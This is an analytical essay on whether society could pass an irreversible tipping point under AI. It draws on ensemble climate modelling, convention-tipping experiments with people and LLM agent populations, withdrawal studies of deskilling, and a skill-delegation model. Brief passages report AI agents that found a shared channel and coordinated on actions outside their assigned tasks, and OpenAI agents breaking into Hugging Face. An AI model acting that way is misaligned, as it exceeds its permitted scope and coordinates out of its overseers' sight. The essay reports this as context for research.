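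The jumps still don't prove that the circulation had two stable states. They could instead be part of a cycle, as budworm outbreaks may be, with sea ice changing quickly and the deep ocean slowly. Huge ice sheets also covered much of North America and northern Europe at the time, so even if the circulation had two stable states then, it may not now.

### Too short a record

Instruments moored across the Atlantic at about 26°N have monitored the ocean's overturning circulation continuously only since 2004. This record of under three decades is short for a circulation that can take a century or more to adjust, and it contains no collapse. A slow weakening would look much the same whether or not a tipping point lay ahead.

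Researchers have therefore looked for warning signals in the fluctuations. Near a fold, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the cubic equation, recovery at r = 0.38, just before the fold, is about a tenth as fast as at r = 0. Disturbances then build up, so the state varies more widely and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. In principle, a single record can show both effects.

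In practice, the standard warning signals may show up too late. In a 2025 study using an ensemble of simulations, they did no better than guessing 200 years ahead of a collapse, so calm readings from the Atlantic today are poor evidence of safety on that timescale. The same caution applies to AI, where few records of human skill or of who makes decisions are even as long as the ocean record.

### Simulated replicates

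Climate scientists account for chance by simulating replicates. In a large ensemble, they run one climate model dozens of times with the same greenhouse gases, changing the starting temperatures by as little as a hundred-trillionth of a degree. Weather is chaotic, so the runs soon diverge. The spread among them shows how much of a change could be due to chance, and researchers treat the real climate as if it were one more run.

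An ensemble can reproduce the random divergence test. In ten runs of a NASA climate model under the same emissions scenario, the Atlantic circulation ended up strong in most runs and much weaker in the rest. An observer inside a single run could not have known that the outcome depended on chance.

All the runs use the same model, however, so they share its mistakes. If none of 100 runs collapses, the probability of collapse in the model is likely to be below 3%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the model lacks a decisive feedback, and that the real circulation would then have a 50% chance of collapsing. The risk from that possibility alone is 10%, and another 10,000 runs would not reduce it. Many real climate models may have a flaw like this, which makes their Atlantic circulation too stable. In these models the circulation carries fresh water into the Atlantic, but observations suggest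 that it carries fresh water out, which would help a collapsed state to persist.

An economist could run a model of an AI-using society 10,000 times on a laptop. If the model's assumptions are right, the spread of results would show how much outcomes could vary by chance. Climate modellers can check many of their assumptions against physics and daily weather, and improve models that fail. The economist has far less to check against, particularly for the feedbacks that would determine whether society passes a point of no return.

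### The dispute over a planetary tipping point

Ecologists have already argued about whether the whole living world can tip. Barnosky and colleagues (2012), in *Approaching a State Shift in Earth's Biosphere*, said that it can, as a lake or a forest can, and that people are pushing it towards such a shift. They estimated that people had converted about 43% of the land to farms and towns. By comparison, about 30% of the land surface lost its ice at the end of the last ice age, which they regard as an earlier planetary shift.

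In *Does the Terrestrial Biosphere Have Planetary Tipping Points?*, Brook and colleagues (2013) accepted that people can tip local and regional ecosystems, but denied that many local tipping points add up to a global one. They argued that a global jump would be more likely if ecosystems responded in similar ways everywhere, continents were strongly connected, and the driver acted uniformly. Land ecosystems meet all three conditions poorly. A rainforest and a tundra respond differently to warming, oceans keep most species apart, and farmers clear land in one region while abandoning it in another. Brook and colleagues therefore expected fairly smooth change at the global scale.

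A simple calculation supports their argument. If 100 regions each have their own fold, and the folds are spread evenly over driver values from 0.2 to 0.6, one region tips for every 0.004 rise in the driver. The world average changes smoothly, even though every region jumps.

Strong connections between regions can undo this, producing a global jump even when the regions differ a good deal. Suppose each region that tips raises the driver everywhere by 0.002, which tips half of another region on average. The loop gain is then 0.5, and a push that directly tips 10 regions ends up tipping about 20. If each region instead raises the driver by 0.005, the loop gain is 1.25, and the first few regions to tip cause the rest to tip as well.

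A smooth global change may also be hard to reverse. Suppose the regions are unconnected and each tips back only when the driver falls as far below zero as its fold was above zero. If the driver rises to 0.4, half of the regions tip, and all of those stay tipped when it returns to 0. Brook and colleagues' argument counts against a sudden planetary jump, but not against a gradual loss that persists after its cause is gone.

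Lenton and Williams (2013) answered in *On the Origin of Planetary-Scale Tipping Points*, agreeing that weakly linked ecosystems are unlikely to cause global tipping. They said that past global tipping points were rare and arose from the planet-wide coupling of life, air, water and ice. They added that evolutionary innovations had triggered some global transformations, so a theory of tipping points has to include evolution as well as folds and networks. For example, microbes evolved a form of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, and their descendants eventually changed the whole atmosphere.

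### The three conditions applied to AI

AI is a more uniform driver than land clearance because a few companies supply models that people use across much of the world. An update can change the behaviour of software in hospitals, banks and schools in many countries within days, and a shared flaw would spread just as fast. But the relevant driver is how people use these models, which varies with wages, language and law. Some governments also restrict foreign models or promote their own.

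Responses also vary between countries and courts. One country may test its doctors without software every few years, while another lets its doctors' unaided skill lapse. A court that requires judges to write out their reasons for a decision will respond differently from one that requires only a signature. This variety makes a simultaneous worldwide collapse of skill less likely, but countries could still lose skill permanently, one after another.

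How strong the connections are depends on the claim. A doctor in Brazil losing skill does little to make a doctor in Norway less skilled, though both losses might have a common cause. Competition creates a stronger connection. If an exporter cuts its costs by leaving decisions to AI, its rivals abroad have a reason to follow, and their customers may come to expect faster answers than people can give. A global jump is therefore more plausible in the share of decisions made by people than in human skill. To judge whether such a jump is likely, researchers would need to know how many more firms or countries follow each one that switches, which nobody has measured on a global scale.

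AI also fits the route that Lenton and Williams describe, in which something new arises in one place and changes conditions everywhere. Their examples make a global transformation by AI more plausible but don't identify a threshold to look for. Oxygen took hundreds of millions of years to build up, and a biologist watching the first oxygen-producing microbes could not have told that they would transform the planet.

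### What civilization lacks

Cosmologists and climate scientists can study a single object mainly because physicists have tested the laws that govern its parts elsewhere. Seawater of a given temperature and saltiness, for example, has the same density in every century. Social scientists know a good deal about how people respond to prices, rules and new tools, but these responses change with time and place, and people may change their behaviour once they hear a prediction about it. Social scientists have no comparable law for calculating how much skill a profession loses for each task it hands to a machine.

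There are also no repeats over time, because general-purpose AI has spread through the world only once and is still spreading. Electricity and printing spread widely too, but neither could take over decision-making. The collapses of past societies provide more cases, but those societies differ from ours in further ways.

Independent measurements of one parameter are scarce as well, though researchers could obtain them. To find out how fast doctors' unaided diagnostic skill is falling, one team could test doctors without AI, and another could study their error rates during software outages. The test might miss the pressure of real work, while an outage might cause errors for reasons unrelated to skill. If both teams found the same rate of decline, neither problem would be likely to explain it. That agreement would narrow the range of values a modeller could choose to produce a fold, though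 it would not show that a fold exists.

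## Small populations and past societies as stand-ins

Nobody can rerun world history, but a researcher can put two dozen strangers into an online game, watch what they do, and start again with two dozen more. Past societies can't be rerun either, though there are many of them to compare. An argument from such a stand-in system to civilization has three premises:

1. The stand-in tips.
2. The mechanism that makes it tip also operates in civilization.
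3. Nothing that exists only at full scale cancels that mechanism.

If all three hold, civilization can tip in the same way. It doesn't follow that it has tipped, or at what point it would.

### Overturning a convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and both partners saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name, although nobody earned anything for group-wide agreement.

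The researchers then added people who were secretly working with them and always used a different name. Where this committed minority made up less than 25% of the group, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. Where it made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the other members were. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and in one pair of groups a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

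A simple rule comes close to this threshold. Suppose everyone remembers the names their last 12 partners used and picks the more common one, tossing a coin if there is a tie. Let C be the committed share of the group and u the share of the other members who use the new name. A random partner then uses the new name with probability

p = C + (1 − C)u

and the next value of u is the probability that the new name wins among 12 such partners. If C is 20%, u settles below 2%, because few people happen to meet enough partners who use the new name. Once C passes about 24%, this low resting place disappears and u climbs to 100%. The model that Centola and colleagues used, which has the same kind of rule, gives 24.3% for large groups. With a memory of only four names, the threshold in this calculation falls to 11%.

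The threshold in the model is a fold, and the driver is the share of committed members. If those members leave after the group switches to the new name, the name stays because it now fills everyone's memory. The experiment kept each minority at a fixed size, so it showed the switch but not whether the new name would stay after the minority left.

### The same game with language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) replaced human participants with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Each population had 24 or 48 agents, all copies of one model, which chose between letters of the alphabet and received a record of their last few encounters. The agents agreed on a letter without central instruction, and repeated runs of the same model could end on different letters. A group committed to another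 letter could overturn the agreed one, but the share of the population it needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already established. With one model, the population abandoned the weaker of two letters even without committed agents.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the threshold for replacing one word with another, for every pair among eight emotion words. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible short history, then calculated what a very large population would do. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a minority of 3% could replace "sadness" with "joy", but the reverse change took more than 63%. Replacing "joy" with "anger" took 21%, and the reverse took 29%. "Trust" gave way to "anticipation" on its own, and no minority of any size could bring it back. Other models had different thresholds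 for the same words. The thresholds also changed with the number of agents, levelling off in large populations.

This variation makes it more credible that conventions can tip. Abrupt switches occur among people and among several language models, and with letters, colours, shapes and emotion words, so they don't depend on one particular game. But the threshold changes by a factor of about 20 when the same two words swap places, so nobody can apply 25%, or any other figure from these experiments, to a country's use of AI. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value. Some pairs of words have no second stable state, so researchers also need to check whether a threshold exists in each new case.

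### A population that passes the ecologists' tests

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran experiments that come close to the four tests from ecology. They gave 50 agents a choice between two opinions. At each step, one agent saw what all the others currently supported and answered which opinion it supported. Agents kept no memory between answers. The balance of opinion, m, runs from −1, when all agents hold one opinion, to +1, when all hold the other. The populations settled where

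m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1, h is the model's own preference, and β is how strongly the majority influences each agent. When the model has no preference and the agents are almost evenly split, a small change in m changes the average of their next answers by β times as much, so β is the loop gain.

The population has two stable states only if β is above 1 and the preference, h, is weak enough. When β is 2, h must be below about 0.27. If h is 0.1, the population can settle at 0.97 or −0.93, and the boundary between them is at −0.20. It therefore settles on the opinion the agents don't prefer once more than about 60% of them hold it. If h is 0.3, the population always settles on the preferred opinion.

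The table gives the results for one model, Gemma 3 27B, and one pair of opinions about how to classify gender.

| Test | What happened |
|---|---|
| Random divergence | With 70% of agents starting on the less favoured opinion, some runs ended near unanimity for it and others near unanimity against it |
| Divergence | Runs that started from an even split went one way, and nearly all runs that started with 90% on the less favoured opinion went the other |
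| Non-recovery | Agents with a fixed opinion joined and later left, and the population kept the opinion they had brought |
| Discontinuity | As the researchers moved the fixed agents' weight from one side to the other and back, the population switched at different points in the two directions |

The discontinuity result is the least secure. At each level after the first, the researchers allowed only 75 update steps before the next change. If one step means one agent's answer, about a fifth of the 50 agents would not have answered in that time, so part of the gap could be a slow response rather than hysteresis. The non-recovery result is stronger, because a slow response in a system with one stable state would look like non-recovery only for a while. The non-recovery result also fits the ecologists' rule about turnover, since an agent without memory is in effect a new member each time it answers.

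The method can also give a negative result. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always ended up favouring renewable energy, even after a large group of fixed agents had pushed it towards fossil fuels. Of 100 pairs of opinions, more than 60% fell in the two-state region for Gemma and about 30% for a version of ChatGPT.

### Which AI claims share the mechanism

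In all these experiments, the feedback comes from conformity, because people and agents gain by matching others or simply follow the majority. Similar feedback could arise when firms hand decisions to AI. If a firm's suppliers all use software that negotiates only with other software, the firm loses business when it goes back to human buyers. The experiments are therefore relevant to claims about the share of decisions made by people. They provide little evidence about how people lose skills they don't practice, because a surgeon who stops operating gets worse whatever other surgeons do.

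Even where the mechanism is the same, its strength may differ. Players in a naming game can switch just by typing a different name, earn the same for matching on either name, and have equal influence. A firm that wants to take decisions back from AI may have to hire and train staff, and AI may be cheaper than people even for a firm whose rivals don't use it. One government can also change the rules for a whole industry. Researchers could test the second premise directly by measuring whether firms become more likely to delegate a decision as more of their rivals do, and whether the effect is strong enough for a loop gain above 1.

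Real societies also mix people and AI. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had mixed groups describe an abstract shape to one another over 40 rounds. Compared with all-human groups, agreement was 8% stronger when AI agents made up an eighth of the group, 23% weaker when they made up a third, and 15% weaker at half. At three quarters, agreement was strong again, but the shared description used the agents' terms, such as "triangle" and "square", where people had seen a sitting rabbit. A study of only the two ends of this range would have missed the dip. With a less capable model, the dip at one third disappeared.

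Chen and colleagues used separate groups for each share of AI agents, so their design can't show whether agreement would return to its old form if the agents left. The separate tanks of water plants that Schröder and colleagues rejected have the same limitation.

### What changes with size

The third premise can fail even for a system made of identical parts. De Marzo and Castellano (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that language models' tendency to follow the majority weakened as their groups grew. Beyond a critical size, which was larger for more capable models, the agents could no longer agree. In the equation above, β falling below 1 has the same effect, because the two stable states merge into one. A researcher who had tested only small groups would have wrongly predicted that groups above the critical size could tip.

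The later experiments by De Marzo and colleagues included populations of 20 to 500 agents. The same S-shaped curve described the agents' answers at different population sizes, but the value of β can vary with size. Even the largest population had far fewer members than a global civilization of billions of people.

Population size also affects how much the outcome depends on chance. Flint, Aiello and colleagues ran the naming game in populations of different sizes in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). For one pair of words, the share of runs that ended on the favoured word rose from 63% in the smallest populations to 100% in the largest. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

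A second stable state can exist even when the outcome is certain. In some of these large populations, agreement on either word would be stable, but a population that starts without a convention always settles on the same one. A thousand identical runs from one starting point can therefore miss the second stable state, and researchers have to vary the starting point to find it.

### Past societies

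Archaeologists can follow whole societies for centuries, whereas experiments with names and opinions last hours. *Loss of Resilience Preceded Transformations of Pre-Hispanic Pueblo Societies* (Scheffer et al., 2021) studies farming communities in what is now the southwestern United States. Tree rings in old building timbers show when people cut the trees, so the researchers could reconstruct building activity year by year. Pueblo societies went through several transformations in which people left their settlements and changed how they lived. Beforehand, building activity showed signs of recovering more slowly from disturbances.

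Slower recovery suggests that a society was becoming fragile, but a system's recovery can slow even if it doesn't have two stable states. In the simple epidemic model described earlier, the infected share of the population returns to its usual level only a tenth as fast when the reproduction number is 1.1 as when it is 2. Recovery slows further as the number approaches 1, yet the infection fades out smoothly and without hysteresis. Krueger and colleagues note that what physicists call "critical" transitions are often continuous in this way, such as the gradual appearance of magnetism in a cooling metal. Researchers would also need to know how often the recovery of building activity slowed without a transformation following.

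*The Vulnerability of Aging States* (Scheffer et al., 2023) examined whether states become more fragile with age. It used the lifespans of hundreds of premodern states to estimate the risk that a state of a given age would end. The risk rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off.

A rising risk is evidence of declining resilience, but not of a fold. Old cars break down more often than new ones because their parts wear out gradually. The levelling off is also hard to interpret, because fragile states disappear first. Suppose half of all states have a 1% risk of ending each year and the other half 0.2%. The average risk is 0.6% at the start, but after 200 years it is only about 0.33%, even though no state has become safer. The surviving states could therefore still be ageing while the average risk levels off.

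### Collapse with neighbours

Past societies that collapsed usually had neighbours. Many Pueblo people who left the Mesa Verde region in the late 1200s joined communities farther south, and their descendants still live in New Mexico and Arizona. A global civilization has no neighbours to take people in or preserve skills it loses.

The effect of neighbours is easy to add to the cubic equation:

dx/dt = r + x − x³ + c(−1 − x)

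The last term pulls a society towards neighbours that have stayed at −1, and c is the strength of their exchange of people, goods and knowledge. Suppose the society has tipped to +1 and the driver has returned to 0. With no exchange, it stays at +1. With c = 0.5, the upper state no longer exists at that driver value, so the society returns to −1. The internal feedback is the same in both cases, so a record of past recoveries could make a global collapse look more reversible than it would be.

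A premodern state could also end when a stronger neighbour conquered it, even if most of its people carried on farming and trading under new rulers. A global civilization can't lose a war to an outsider, so the survival record of premodern states may overstate its risk from outside conquest.

### Simulated societies as replicates

Researchers can run a population of language models many times from the same start, which they can't do with history. In their 2025 study, Flint and colleagues did this with little computation. An agent choosing between two words, with a memory of up to five encounters, can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers queried the model once for its probabilities in each case and stored them, so later runs needed no further calls to the model. For one pair of words, they collected 100,000 runs.

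As with large ensembles of a climate model, all these runs share the faults of their underlying model. Their spread shows how much the simulation varies, and it can change completely with a different model. In populations of 24, Llama agents ended on the same word almost every time, whereas Qwen agents often split between the two. Given a choice between "her" and "his", populations using either of two models tended towards "her" and those using either of two others tended towards "his", although single agents of all four started with nearly the same preferences. If an analyst treated the share of runs with a given outcome as its real-world probability, the answer would depend on which company's model they used.

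The world also varies for reasons that these simulations leave out, such as elections, wars and inventions. Copies of one model are more alike than people are. In the mixed groups that Chen and colleagues studied, the AI agents' descriptions were much more similar to one another than the people's were, even before anyone had interacted. A society simulated with a single model may therefore be too uniform, and may react to a shock all at once where real people would react in different ways.

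Flint Ashery and colleagues say that testing norms on AI agents under stresses such as pandemics or wars would be justified if the agents behaved exactly like people. Their own results give reason to doubt that agents do. Groups of agents that started with no preference between two letters still drifted towards one of them, and the thresholds varied far more than in the human groups. Researchers can check for such differences by running the same game with people and with agents, but only if the game is small enough for people to play.

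Inferring from a simulation to the real world takes fewer steps when the claim is about AI agents themselves, such as the claim that trading programs could lock into a harmful convention, because the simulated agents can be copies of the real ones. Such conventions already form outside planned experiments. Flint and colleagues cite a case in which agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a shared channel, developed ways of coordinating within hours, and within days agreed on a course of action outside their assigned tasks. Differences in size and variety still limit the inference. All the agents in a simulated population came from the same model and could meet any other, whereas real populations combine different models, which their makers replace every few months.

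## What happens when AI is withdrawn from part of society

Nobody can easily remove AI from the whole world, but hospitals, schools and even a country have gone without it after using it. Each interruption can serve as a withdrawal test, in which someone takes AI away from a person, firm or country and observes whether the earlier state returns. This test resembles the downward half of the ecologists' discontinuity test, applied to part of civilization.

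Suppose a hospital introduces software that helps doctors find tumours, then withdraws it. To learn whether the doctors' own skill has declined and whether it recovers, researchers have to test them without the software at least three times: before its introduction, just after its withdrawal, and again later. The result counts as hysteresis if unaided performance stays below its original level for longer than ordinary relearning takes. Researchers could estimate relearning time from doctors who return after a long illness or parental leave, who are also out of practice. The researchers also need a control group of doctors who never had the software.

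### Doctors who lose their software

Much of the concern about lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible polyps (small growths) on the screen during the procedure. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, looking only at procedures done without the software. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found an adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

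According to the review, a change in the patients or the season could explain some of this fall. The doctors also kept using the software in other procedures during the second period, so the study measured a loss during exposure to AI rather than after its withdrawal. It did not track any recovery.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics carried out, first without AI software, then with it, then after it was withdrawn. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

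| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced doctors appeared to keep part of their gain mostly because those among them who had always found more polyps did more of the later procedures. If each doctor in the group had kept exactly their starting rate, the group's rate after removal would have been 35.8%.

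This is the closest thing to a proper withdrawal test of a professional skill, and it shows no sign of a point of no return. But it can't rule out a modest loss, because the margins of error allow for a fall of about five percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures after the software was removed. Ordinary learning could also have hidden a loss among the inexperienced doctors, since their later procedures came an average of about 17 months after their first ones, and there was no group without the software to show how much they would have learned anyway.

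Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may disappear once the software is gone. That would fit both studies, but neither recorded a recovery. The Norwegian doctors used the software throughout the middle phase, so nobody knows whether their unaided skill fell and recovered or never fell.

If a later study finds a loss, researchers will have to follow the doctors long enough to see whether it lasts. Research on trainees that Pedersen and colleagues cite suggests that a doctor needs 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to reach an adequate detection rate. Relearning should take fewer procedures than learning from scratch, so if a doctor still found fewer adenomas after several hundred unaided procedures, the loss would be a serious candidate for hysteresis. None of the Norwegian doctors did more than 260 after the AI was removed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall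 in the detection rate from 28% to 22%, researchers would also need about 800 procedures in each period, even if every procedure were independent.

A longer study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection did not decline over three years of using the software. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. But the doctors in Norway and Poland had learned the procedure before the software arrived. The worry about a permanent loss of skill mainly concerns a later generation of doctors who will never have worked without the software, and only studies of those doctors can test it.

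### Students who never learned the skill

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on people who were still learning. Nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics in three groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. One group could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, for anything, including the answers. Another had a tutoring version that gave hints based on teachers' advice, and the third had only its usual materials.

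During practice, the unrestricted chatbot raised students' scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. When the students then worked without AI, those who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had a chatbot. The tutor largely prevented this loss. A society that adopts AI may therefore lose little skill if people use it in a way that keeps them practising.

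Bastani and colleagues measured the size of this loss but not how long it lasted. The students had learned less than their classmates rather than lost a skill they once had, and an ordinary month of lessons might have closed the gap. A school could check by teaching all three groups without AI for a term and then testing them again. If the gap remained even after the students who had used the chatbot had caught up on unaided practice, missing the first round of practice would have done lasting damage. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) fits a model to results that include these and the Polish ones. The model predicts almost no recovery below a certain level of skill, but neither Bastani's study nor the Polish one tested that prediction.

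Experiments have also taken AI away, but only briefly. In one part of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading-comprehension problems, and about half of the people had AI at first. Everyone did the last three problems without AI, and those who had used it earlier solved fewer and skipped more. They had all solved a problem unaided at the start, so the result suggests less effort as well as less learning. Three problems are too few to show whether their persistence soon recovered.

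In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which some of them could pay for AI help. Between the first and last phases, people without access to AI improved by 1.95 correct items per minute, compared with 1.32 for those offered cheap help. The statistical evidence for this difference was weak, and both groups improved, so AI may have slowed learning without reducing existing skills.

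*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm after the assistant was gone, and people with less education did slightly better than those who had never had it. But the follow-up questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, so they could reuse what the AI had told them. The reading and puzzle experiments gave people further problems to solve alone. Those two experiments are closer to the claim about lost skill, because a surgeon facing a new patient has to solve a new case. All three measured performance soon after AI use ended, too early to tell a temporary loss from a permanent one.

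### A country without ChatGPT

Italy lost official access to ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, when its data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. Access returned four weeks later. When withdrawal is voluntary, the people who give up AI may be those who need it least. The ban avoided this common problem because it applied to everyone in the country at once.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 software developers in Italy, France and Portugal on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared changes in Italy with those in the other two countries over 16 weeks. During the ban, Italian developers' output of new projects, code updates and proposed changes fell by 6.4%. In the four weeks after the ban, their output was within 1% of its earlier level.

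The apparent recovery was in developers' work with AI. ChatGPT had come out four months before the ban, so developers could already use it during the comparison period. The 6.4% fall may mean only that AI had been helping them. To show that they had become worse at working without it, researchers would need to compare their output during the ban with their output before ChatGPT existed.

The estimates from the ban are too imprecise to show whether developers were adapting to working without AI. Compared with the week before the ban, Italian developers' output was 7.9% lower in the first week, 0.7% lower in the third and 7.4% lower in the fourth. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly six to nine percentage points.

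Output fell most among novices, whom Bonabi and colleagues define as the quarter of developers with the newest accounts. Novices' output dropped by 15.2% during the ban, and the researchers report that it had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. But by then it did not differ significantly from its level before the ban, so the evidence for a lasting disruption is weak.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) reached a different conclusion about the same ban. It compared the output of over 36,000 developers in only the four working days before the ban and the first four after it. It found no overall change, but less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the ban. The paper replaced an earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*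 (2023), which had reported that software releases by developers with an employer or other affiliation fell by about half for two working days before recovering.

Some of this disagreement may come from differences in method. Kreitmeir and Raschky count about half of all developers as less experienced, use Austria, France and Spain for comparison, and record whether a developer did anything on a given day, not how much. But even for the first week of the ban, one team found a clear fall and the other found none. When reasonable choices of method can change the sign of an effect, a single national ban is weak evidence about how a country copes without AI.

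Italy also didn't lose AI completely. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in searches for virtual private networks, which make a computer appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, also remained available. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by similar amounts in programming languages that Copilot supported and in those it didn't, so few developers seem to have switched to it. Such a ban would be harder to enforce today, because people can run many capable models on their own computers.

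### Companies that stop for a few weeks

Some claims hold that competition has made it impossible for anyone to stop developing AI. Two companies interrupted part of their work in the summer of 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause followed a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

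Later that month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a partial pause at Anthropic, another large AI company. Anthropic had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, suspended the training exercises it considered riskier.

These pauses refute the claim that a leading company can't stop even briefly. They are weak evidence about whether a company could stop for a year while its rivals continued, or whether all of them could stop together. A longer pause probably does a company more harm, as customers and staff begin to leave, so a company that can withstand two weeks may not withstand 50. In late September OpenAI announced another pause, this time without an end date. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. We will learn more from the length of that pause,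 and from what rivals do meanwhile, than from the two weeks in August.

The companies had planned to resume training, so the fact that they did isn't hysteresis. The pauses also didn't test whether society can manage without AI, because people kept using the models the companies had already released.

### Whether 190 countries make 190 tests

Each of the world's roughly 190 countries could in principle withdraw AI, but their results would not be independent, because countries buy the same models and sell in the same markets. Comparing countries therefore does not provide the replicates that a single civilization lacks.

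Statisticians can work out how much this matters. Suppose researchers measure the change in some skill in n countries, and the results for each pair of countries have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho). A correlation of 0 means that the results are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they always move together. If the variance of a single result is σ², the average of n independent results has a variance of σ²/n. With correlation, the variance of the average rises to

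σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

because each country's result partly repeats those of the other n − 1. The same variance would come from a smaller number of independent countries, which is called the effective sample size:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Worth of 20 countries | Worth of 190 countries | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 190 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 17 | 66 | 100 |
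| 0.1 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If half of the variation in results comes from causes that all countries share, such as an update to a popular model, the correlation between countries, ρ, is 0.5, and 190 countries provide about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more countries hardly helps, because averaging doesn't remove the shared causes. If ρ is 0.1, the 190 countries are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for the effects of AI, but it is probably higher for the behaviour of software companies than for the skills of primary-school teachers.

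Countries that have kept out foreign models may be more independent test cases. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the countries where ChatGPT was not accessible. But China has powerful models of its own, and these countries differ from most others in so many ways that it would be hard to tell whether AI caused any difference in outcomes.

The formula applies to averages, and it understates how much comparisons can show. If 95 countries withdrew AI and 95 kept it, a shared cause that affected all of them equally would cancel out when researchers subtracted one group's average from the other's. At a correlation of 0.5, the difference would have half the variance it would have if the countries were independent. Researchers could therefore learn something by comparing Italy with its neighbours, even though they all use similar software.

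Such a comparison can estimate what happens when some countries withdraw AI while the rest keep it. The outcome could be better or worse if every country withdrew it.

Outside help can make a loss look easier to reverse, as it did for past societies with neighbours. If a country recovered a lost skill by hiring foreign engineers, its recovery would be weak evidence that the whole world could recover.

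Competition can make withdrawing AI harder for one country than it would be for all countries together. If one country makes its banks return lending decisions to people, foreign banks that still use AI may offer cheaper loans and take their customers. The government might then give up, and observers might conclude that nobody can go back. If every country made the change at once, no bank could use AI to undercut the others, and the same policy might hold. So a failed withdrawal by one country doesn't show that the world has passed a point of no return in how it makes decisions.

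Researchers could reduce both problems by studying larger parts of the world. A trading bloc that withdrew AI would rely less on outside help and face less outside competition than a single country would. But there are few such blocs, and researchers have fewer cases to compare as the test gets closer to a global reversal.

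## What a fitted model with a threshold shows

A modeller can write down how skill and AI use affect each other and work out what follows, without withdrawing AI. A model that Park and colleagues published in March 2026 predicts that human capability will collapse once AI capability passes about 0.85, on a scale where 1 is expert human performance. They put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 0.86. If they are right, society passed this threshold more than three years ago.

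### Two equations

The model follows two quantities. H is human capability, from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full competence), and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, from 0 to 1. If everyone delegates the same share, the equations are:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at a rate α, but only from the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D. Learning is slow for beginners, who have little to build on, and for experts, who have little left to learn. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning. The last term is forgetting, which happens at a rate β and grows with delegation.

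In the second equation, K is the capability of AI. People delegate more when K exceeds their own capability, and γ sets how strongly they respond. They also delegate more when others do, and δ sets the strength of this bandwagon effect.

For K below 1, the system has two stable states. In the autonomous state, people have full skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). In the dependent state, they have no skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). With the paper's baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) and K = 0.85, a population that starts at H = 0.95 and D = 0.05 delegates less over time and gains skill. One that starts at H = 0.8 and D = 0.4 delegates more and loses skill, which gives it further reason to delegate.

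### Where the figure of 0.85 comes from

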